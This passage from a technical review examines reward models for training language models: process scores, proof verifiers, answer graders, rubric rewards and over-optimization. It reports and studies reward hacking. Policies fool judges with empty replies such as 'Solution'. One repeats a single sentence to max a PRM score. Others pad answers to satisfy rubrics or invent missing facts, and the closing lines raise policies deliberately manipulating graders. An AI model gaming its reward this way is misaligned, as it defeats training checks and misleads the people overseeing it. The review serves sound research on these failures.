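| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

PAPO separates the sound solution from the flawed one by 2 points, while the product separates them by 1.2. Tan and colleagues also credit PAPO with restoring the signal in groups where every answer is right. This improves on the answer check but not on the product, because when every answer is right, the product equals the process score and both methods compute the same advantages. PAPO's lead over the product must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

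The separate normalisation can make PAPO penalise a solution with a right answer more than one with a wrong answer. Suppose eight of 16 answers are right and the judge finds a minor flaw in just one of those eight solutions. That solution's total advantage is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, which is lower than the −1 given to each wrong answer. The penalty is the same if the judge is mistaken and the solution is sound.

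Even so, the results were consistent across models:

| Model | OlympiadBench, answer check (%) | OlympiadBench, PAPO (%) | Gain averaged over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3 | 38.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 61.1 | 5.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2 | 73.4 | 4.0 |

PAPO won 28 of the 30 comparisons on individual tests, which also covered science questions and programming. It improved several variants of GRPO too. Part of the gain may come from the judge. It has 20 billion parameters, more than any of the policies, and is given a reference solution, while the answer check uses only the final answer.

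Liu and colleagues describe three related designs, including Posterior-GRPO and PROF. Posterior-GRPO, for programming, adds a process reward only when the outcome is correct. PROF uses the PRM to choose training examples. It keeps right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones, and drops solutions whose step scores don't match the correctness of the answer.

When an answer is wrong, VPPO uses a PRM to find the first incorrect step, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. If a solution goes from 2*x* + 6 = 14 to 2*x* = 20 and then *x* = 10, VPPO would reward the first line and penalise the other two, whereas ordinary GRPO would penalise all three. When every answer in a group is wrong, PAPO gives no signal, but the scores from RSP, Gan and colleagues' PRM, can still provide one.

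### How far the gains can be trusted

The gains in many of these experiments are harder to interpret because they used Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward has little or nothing to do with the right answer, whereas the same rewards often fail to help Llama and OLMo models. This is probably because training brings out habits the Qwen models already had. So a rise from 39.5% to 49.3% after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PURE's PRM doesn't show by itself that the model learned anything from the step scores.

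Comparisons with an answer check on the same model are more reliable, because the spurious part of the gain should appear in both results. They can still mislead, since one reward might bring out behaviors the model already had faster than another. Results on model families other than Qwen are more convincing, but there are few. Setlur and colleagues used Gemma, and Tan and colleagues included one non-Qwen model, SmolLM3, among their five. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained only Qwen models.

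It is also unclear whether step scores matter more or less as policies get stronger. In PAPO's experiments, the average gain on mathematics grew from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.9 points at 14 billion. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding step scores to answer checks raised the strongest model's result only from 83.16% to 83.38%. The largest policy that any of these teams trained by reinforcement learning had 14 billion parameters.

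## Rewarding proofs and other work without an answer key

Checking answers on just a tenth of the problems kept PURE's training stable. But proofs and medical advice have no short answer to check, so a trained scorer has to supply most or all of the reward. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Proofs are the easier case because a scorer can at least look for a step that does not follow.

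### Scoring a proof

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and judges them. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

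The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a generative reward model that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier's reward is:

*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The three-line algebra solution, submitted as a proof that *x* = 4, should get 0 from this verifier, although it passes an answer check.

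This reward has a loophole, because the verifier can give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. It could give the algebra 0 and object only to the last line, which is the one line that follows from the line before it. To close the loophole, experts graded the verifier's written analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks that the faults in an analysis exist and that they justify the score. The verifier's reward became:

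*R*<sub>V</sub> = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

*R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, an output with the right score but invented faults now earns little or no reward.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier graded the analyses and had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

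### Rewarding honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore trained it to follow each proof *Y* with a self-assessment *Z*, and rewarded both. With the format term set to 1, the reward is:

*R* = 0.76 *R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24 *R*<sub>Z</sub>

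*R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*<sub>Z</sub> is *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>, where *R*<sub>score</sub> now measures how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> grades the written self-assessment. If *R*<sub>meta</sub> is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | *R*<sub>Y</sub> | *R*<sub>Z</sub> | Total reward |
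|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A policy that writes a flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it grades the proof as flawed and 0 if it grades it as correct. A correct proof that the policy grades as correct receives 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing.

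The formula rewards the policy for stating its best guess rather than its calibrated uncertainty. Suppose a proof deserves a score of either 1 or 0, and the policy gives it a 60% chance of deserving 1. Claiming a score of 1 earns an average of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 from the second term, compared with 0.12 for claiming 0.5 and 0.096 for claiming 0, so the policy does best by claiming full marks.

The reward also measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a serious error in a policy's proof, the policy earns 1 for calling the proof correct but only 0.76 for admitting the error and giving the proof a score of 0.

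### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a fault *m* times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

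In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team says that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated analyses help because a verifier that usually misses an error may still catch it occasionally. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, a proof containing it gets a label of 1 no matter how many analyses the verifier writes, and the next verifier learns to accept that error.

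### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the team used the trained model in a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. It then revised the 64 best proofs using their analyses, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

| Test | Result | Who graded the proofs |
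|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
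| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Proofs improved over up to eight attempts | Its own verifier |

Both olympiad results reached gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. These contest results are the most convincing because people graded the proofs. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weaker because only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy the verifier that graded the proofs. The contest scores come from the whole system with a very large search, so they don't measure how much meta-verification or the self-assessment reward contributed.

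### A verifier with cheaper labels

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agreement among models to reduce the need for expert labels. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. Annotators then checked samples from each batch, and the team threw out any batch in which they disagreed with the models too often. Of the 30 batches, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to label the whole training set of about 20,000 proofs by hand.

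Requiring unanimous verdicts favours proofs that are easy to judge. DeepSeek's procedure instead uses extra computation to check proofs whose faults a single analysis may miss.

ProofVerifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on a proof and earns a reward only if the verdict is right. The team added a second model that cancels the reward when the analysis repeats itself or jumps to a conclusion. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this second model does not check whether the faults listed in the analysis exist.

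Differences in length also destabilised training. A verifier can accept a proof in a few lines, but it may need pages to locate an error. GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so every token in a short response counts for more, and the analyses shrank until they were nearly empty. Giving every token equal weight instead made them long and repetitive. The team combined the two, with this weight for each token of response *i*:

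*w*<sub>i</sub> = 0.6 / (*G* × *n*<sub>i</sub>) + 0.4 / Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub>

*G* is the number of responses in the group and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the length of response *i* in tokens. If a group has two responses, one with 100 tokens and the other with 900, the shorter one gets 50% of the total weight under GRPO, 10% with equal token weights and 34% with the combination.

Training raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs, and that of the 8-billion-parameter verifier from 71.6% to 76.8%. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%, and a verifier that accepted every proof would score 59%. The smaller verifier was much better at accepting good proofs than at rejecting bad ones. Its results by type of error imply that it rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs, so if it were used to train a model, it would reward more than two in five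 of them.

The team also used the smaller verifier to choose among candidate proofs, and it chose better than the model it was trained from. They left using it to train a proof-writing policy to future work, so it is still unknown how reliable its verdicts would be when a policy is optimised against them.

### When a formal checker is enough

A learned verifier is unnecessary when the problem has a faithful formal statement and the policy can write the proof in a language such as Lean. The proof checker's verdict can then be the whole reward. In a formal version of the algebra example, Lean would reject the step 2*x* + 3 = 14 because it does not follow from 2(*x* + 3) = 14.

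Formal systems can also compete on difficult problems. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose. An earlier formal system, AlphaProof, reached silver-medal level at IMO 2024 but needed a lot of computation.

A learned verifier is still useful when a problem exists only in prose, because someone or something must judge whether a formal version states the same problem. It can also reward informal reasoning that a policy later turns into a formal proof. Shao and colleagues note that better informal reasoning from reasoning models already helps formal systems find many more valid proofs with the same computation.

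### Comparing with a reference answer

Many questions outside mathematics have a known answer, but a simple program cannot reliably check responses against it because a correct response may be worded differently. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a rule could verify the answers to only 60.3% of their mathematics problems and 45.4% of their questions from other subjects.

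Researchers took multiple-choice exam questions from at least 48 college subjects, including law, medicine and economics, and deleted the wrong options to make open questions. A grader model reads the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, then judges whether the two answers match. The reward is either 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or the probability the grader assigns to a match. The grader doesn't need to solve the question, so its task is much easier than judging a response without a reference answer. Like an answer check, it ignores the reasoning.

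Su and colleagues trained a grader with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with yes-or-no rewards from either this grader or a rule that accepted any response containing the reference answer:

| Reward | Training problems | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 20,000 | 58.2 | 26.2 |
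| Rule | 100,000 | 51.7 | 16.9 |
| Trained grader | 20,000 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| Trained grader | 100,000 | 65.0 | 35.0 |

Using more problems improved results with the trained grader but eventually worsened them with the rule, perhaps because a policy can satisfy the rule by mentioning several possible answers.

Qwen2.5-72B was used both to train the grader and to mark the test answers, which gives policies trained with the grader an advantage. Its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86, so they don't just reflect one model's quirks. But the two models could still make the same errors.

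### Rubrics as rewards

When good responses can differ widely, as with medical advice, a single reference answer is a poor standard. A rubric instead lists what a response should include or avoid, and a judge model checks it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

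*R* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>

Here *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer check is the special case with a single criterion.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has one essential criterion, explaining when to seek urgent care, plus two important and two optional ones. The essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, and all five weights add up to 3.0. A response that meets only the essential criterion gets 0.33, while one that misses it but meets the other four gets 0.67.

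Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how much a missing item matters. This worked best overall. On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. The GPQA gain is more independent evidence because the answers are known, whereas GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores.

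A further experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Models that saw a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. When models wrote rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the rubrics worked no better than giving the judge the reference answer directly.

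Rubrics can also supplement answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used answer checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric reward can go wrong if the judge credits a response for criteria it does not meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rechecked the responses.

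At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned a related topic instead of making the required claim.

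The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce them without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

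A better judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training in medicine, the panel preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% if it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Longer responses could therefore gain more points and lose few for their extra false claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights.

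*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested one possible cause by keeping the criteria and changing how they are combined. With the usual weighted sum, training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Shortening the responses by 42% did not help.

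The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, if the essential and important criteria form one group, weighted 2.4, and the optional ones form another, weighted 0.6, the score for the response that misses only the essential criterion falls from 0.67 to 0.20. But the score for the response that meets only the essential criterion also falls, from 0.33 to 0, so a poor grouping can lower the score of a response that gets the main decision right.

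Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score. ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric, better than the weighted sum on both. It was still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both measures, so no physician judged them.

The damage varied by domain. Two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy's creative writing, and preferred its dialogue in most comparisons. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in about 99% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90%. A judge model's overall preferences are therefore not a reliable check on a rubric either.

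*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step.

These papers name their judges, but the policies they trained are small open models. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which includes work from a ByteDance internship, used the company's Doubao-mini to supply the rewards but trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It gives little evidence about the graders ByteDance uses to train its own products.

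### Rubrics written by models

Developers who want rubrics for thousands of prompts usually have a model write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how good such rubrics are on 1,147 pairs of responses. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses. Each judge then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric:

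| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Expert rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Writing more rubrics did not help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics per question and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two expert criteria.

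Five methods of generating rubrics reproduced between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. An unmatched criterion can still be reasonable, but some reversed the experts' verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the calculation, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. A policy trained with that rubric as its reward would learn to invent missing facts.

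The gap may be smaller in training when reference answers are available. The judges in RubricBench wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone. Gunjal and colleagues' models also saw a reference answer, and training a policy with their rubrics worked about as well as using human-written ones. Even with the experts' rubrics, though, the judges in the table chose the wrong response in about one pair in six. In one case, a judge noted that a response failed an essential criterion, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

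## How optimization exploits a reward model's errors

A reward model can be accurate on most solutions and still be a poor target for optimization. Researchers usually measure its accuracy on solutions sampled without regard to their scores, but best-of-N, search and reinforcement learning favour the solutions that score highest. A solution can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stronger optimization finds more solutions of both kinds.

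### Why high scores disappoint

Suppose a score is the sum of a solution's true quality and a random error unrelated to quality, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of solutions with score *s*:

E[quality | *s*] = *s* × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and error vary equally, solutions that score 2 have an average quality of 1. The error averages zero across all solutions, but high-scoring solutions are more likely to have positive errors.

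Random error of this kind shrinks the benefit of optimization without reversing it. Solutions that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5, so selecting for higher scores still improves quality. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as scores rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this happens mainly because optimization moves the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

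### Over-optimization curves

Tracking this decline with human graders would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from Ouyang and colleagues' work on following instructions. They used it to label 90,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized a policy against each proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

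They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

*R*<sub>BoN</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

*R*<sub>RL</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, where the gold score is 1. Reaching it takes about 150 samples, since the KL divergence of best-of-N is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. With 60,000 samples, *d* rises only to 3.2, but the gold score falls to 0.66.

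The best-of-N formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. More training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance.

These experiments used general instructions, not reasoning problems, and the gold scorer was itself a reward model. The proxies were trained on its labels and may share its errors, which would make over-optimization look milder than it would to a person. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that methods like DPO also over-optimize, even though they have no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

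The 2022 study gave no clean rule for how much more optimization a larger dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove one for a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed quality. The gain in quality is at most:

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the cap on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of quality. If *p* is 0.01 and *M* is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so raising *K* beyond 7.6 cannot raise the limit above 3.9σ. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the limit is 4.9σ, only a quarter higher.

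They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. This is strong evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log *M* explained 99.0%. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so it is still unclear whether the rule holds when a policy is being trained.

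### Testing style against logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, looked for the same weakness in PRMs. They took solutions from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o edit them, and measured how the scores changed. Some edits changed only the wording, which should leave a score alone. Others broke the logic, for example by changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution. The table gives the average change for two PRMs with 7 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

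| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either PRM's scores, as it should, but the effects of the other edits varied. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell sharply when an edit left the solution just as fluent but the numbers no longer matched. Some inserted assumptions may also have been harmless. In one example, the edited solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues with the original calculation.

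Text optimized specifically to raise the score fooled a smaller Skywork PRM easily and the two larger PRMs much less.

The team then trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM flags wrong steps, and the team scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a solution with no mathematics had no wrong step to lower its score.

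To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43% of the gain, which the team attributes to style. The other 57% is not necessarily better reasoning, because an impressive-looking structure or extra steps that lead nowhere would also survive rewording. The calculation also leaves out any effect of rewording on the untrained policy's solutions, but this is probably small, since rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average.

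The training runs were a harsh test. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters had little chance of solving AIME problems, and 3–4% accuracy is only about one problem in 30. When correct solutions are this rare, the policy has few examples of better reasoning to learn from, so changing its style is almost the only way to raise its score. The runs also lacked the kind of answer checks that kept PURE's training stable. They show that a score can rise without accuracy improving, but they cover only two PRMs and are weak evidence of how soon this would happen with a stronger policy.

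### Why PRMs over-credit plausible steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) traces some of these errors to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are labelled correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first mistake. Cross-entropy training scores each step separately, so when it is unclear whether a step is right, predicting "correct" usually gives the lower expected loss. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. Not every PRM over-credits wrong steps this way. GenPRM, a generative model of the same size, accepted only 26.1% of them, though it also rejected nearly half of the correct steps.

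The paper argues that accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting good work. Suppose a scorer can only accept or reject a solution, and best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. If a share *p* of the policy's solutions is right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a share *a* of the wrong ones, accuracy with very many samples approaches:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, accuracy is limited to 33%, no matter how many solutions the policy writes. If the scorer instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects half of the right ones, accuracy approaches 100% as the policy writes more solutions, because the scorer eventually accepts a right one.

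This contrast disappears when a scorer makes both kinds of error. If it accepts half of the wrong solutions and rejects half of the correct ones, the limit is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, no better than choosing at random. Rejecting correct solutions is therefore harmless in the long run only if the scorer never accepts wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to compare steps instead of judging each one alone. It pairs a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their scores. Human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The team also used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. In the algebra example, *x* = 4 could serve as the wrong first step and 2*x* + 6 = 14 as the right one. This trains the PRM to score a true statement lower when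 it comes too early, but the PRM may also learn to penalise a policy that legitimately skips a line.

Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates by a wide margin and moves on to closer ones. If the PRM prefers the wrong step in a pair, the team drops that pair as too hard to learn from, even though such pairs are the clearest examples of over-crediting.

| Version of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) | PRMBench score |
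|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Further training, each step judged alone | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

Further training on the expanded data barely helped when the PRM judged each step alone, so the comparison loss appears to matter more than the extra examples. PRISM still accepts almost half of the wrong steps and rejects three times as many correct ones as before. Its F1 scores on ProcessBench's four problem sets changed by between −1.9 and +0.6 points, so the improvement didn't carry over to finding the first error.

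PRISM improved the choice of answers in both best-of-N and beam search, but the results in reinforcement learning were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM as its reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for one trained with the original PRM, but it did slightly worse on two harder tests. The paper doesn't report the policy's scores before training, so it is unclear whether training with either PRM improved the policy.

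### Judges that accept empty answers

A policy can learn to fool even a judge that only has to match answers against a reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked as correct. The Qwen PRM produced almost the same behaviour in *Reward Under Attack*, although the two scorers work differently.

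Zhao and colleagues gave ten empty responses of this kind, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions:

| Judge | Accepted on average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Su and colleagues' trained grader | 1.1 | 11.5 |
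| Master-RM 7B, trained against empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed well with human graders on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). A test on such responses would therefore have missed its errors on answers that are just a colon, because policies rarely give those answers until they are rewarded for them.

Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking a vote of five did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised its rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, cutting the larger judge's rate on GSM8K to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own answer with the reference. On the two sets of general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on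 one, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues caution that outside mathematics, judges often need to see the question.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool with such simple inputs.

### When the policy aims at the grader

Any of these failures can arise when the policy produces an overrated response by chance and is then rewarded for it, even if the policy cannot detect that it is being scored. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected their curves to stop holding if policies became capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, which they thought their own models could not do.

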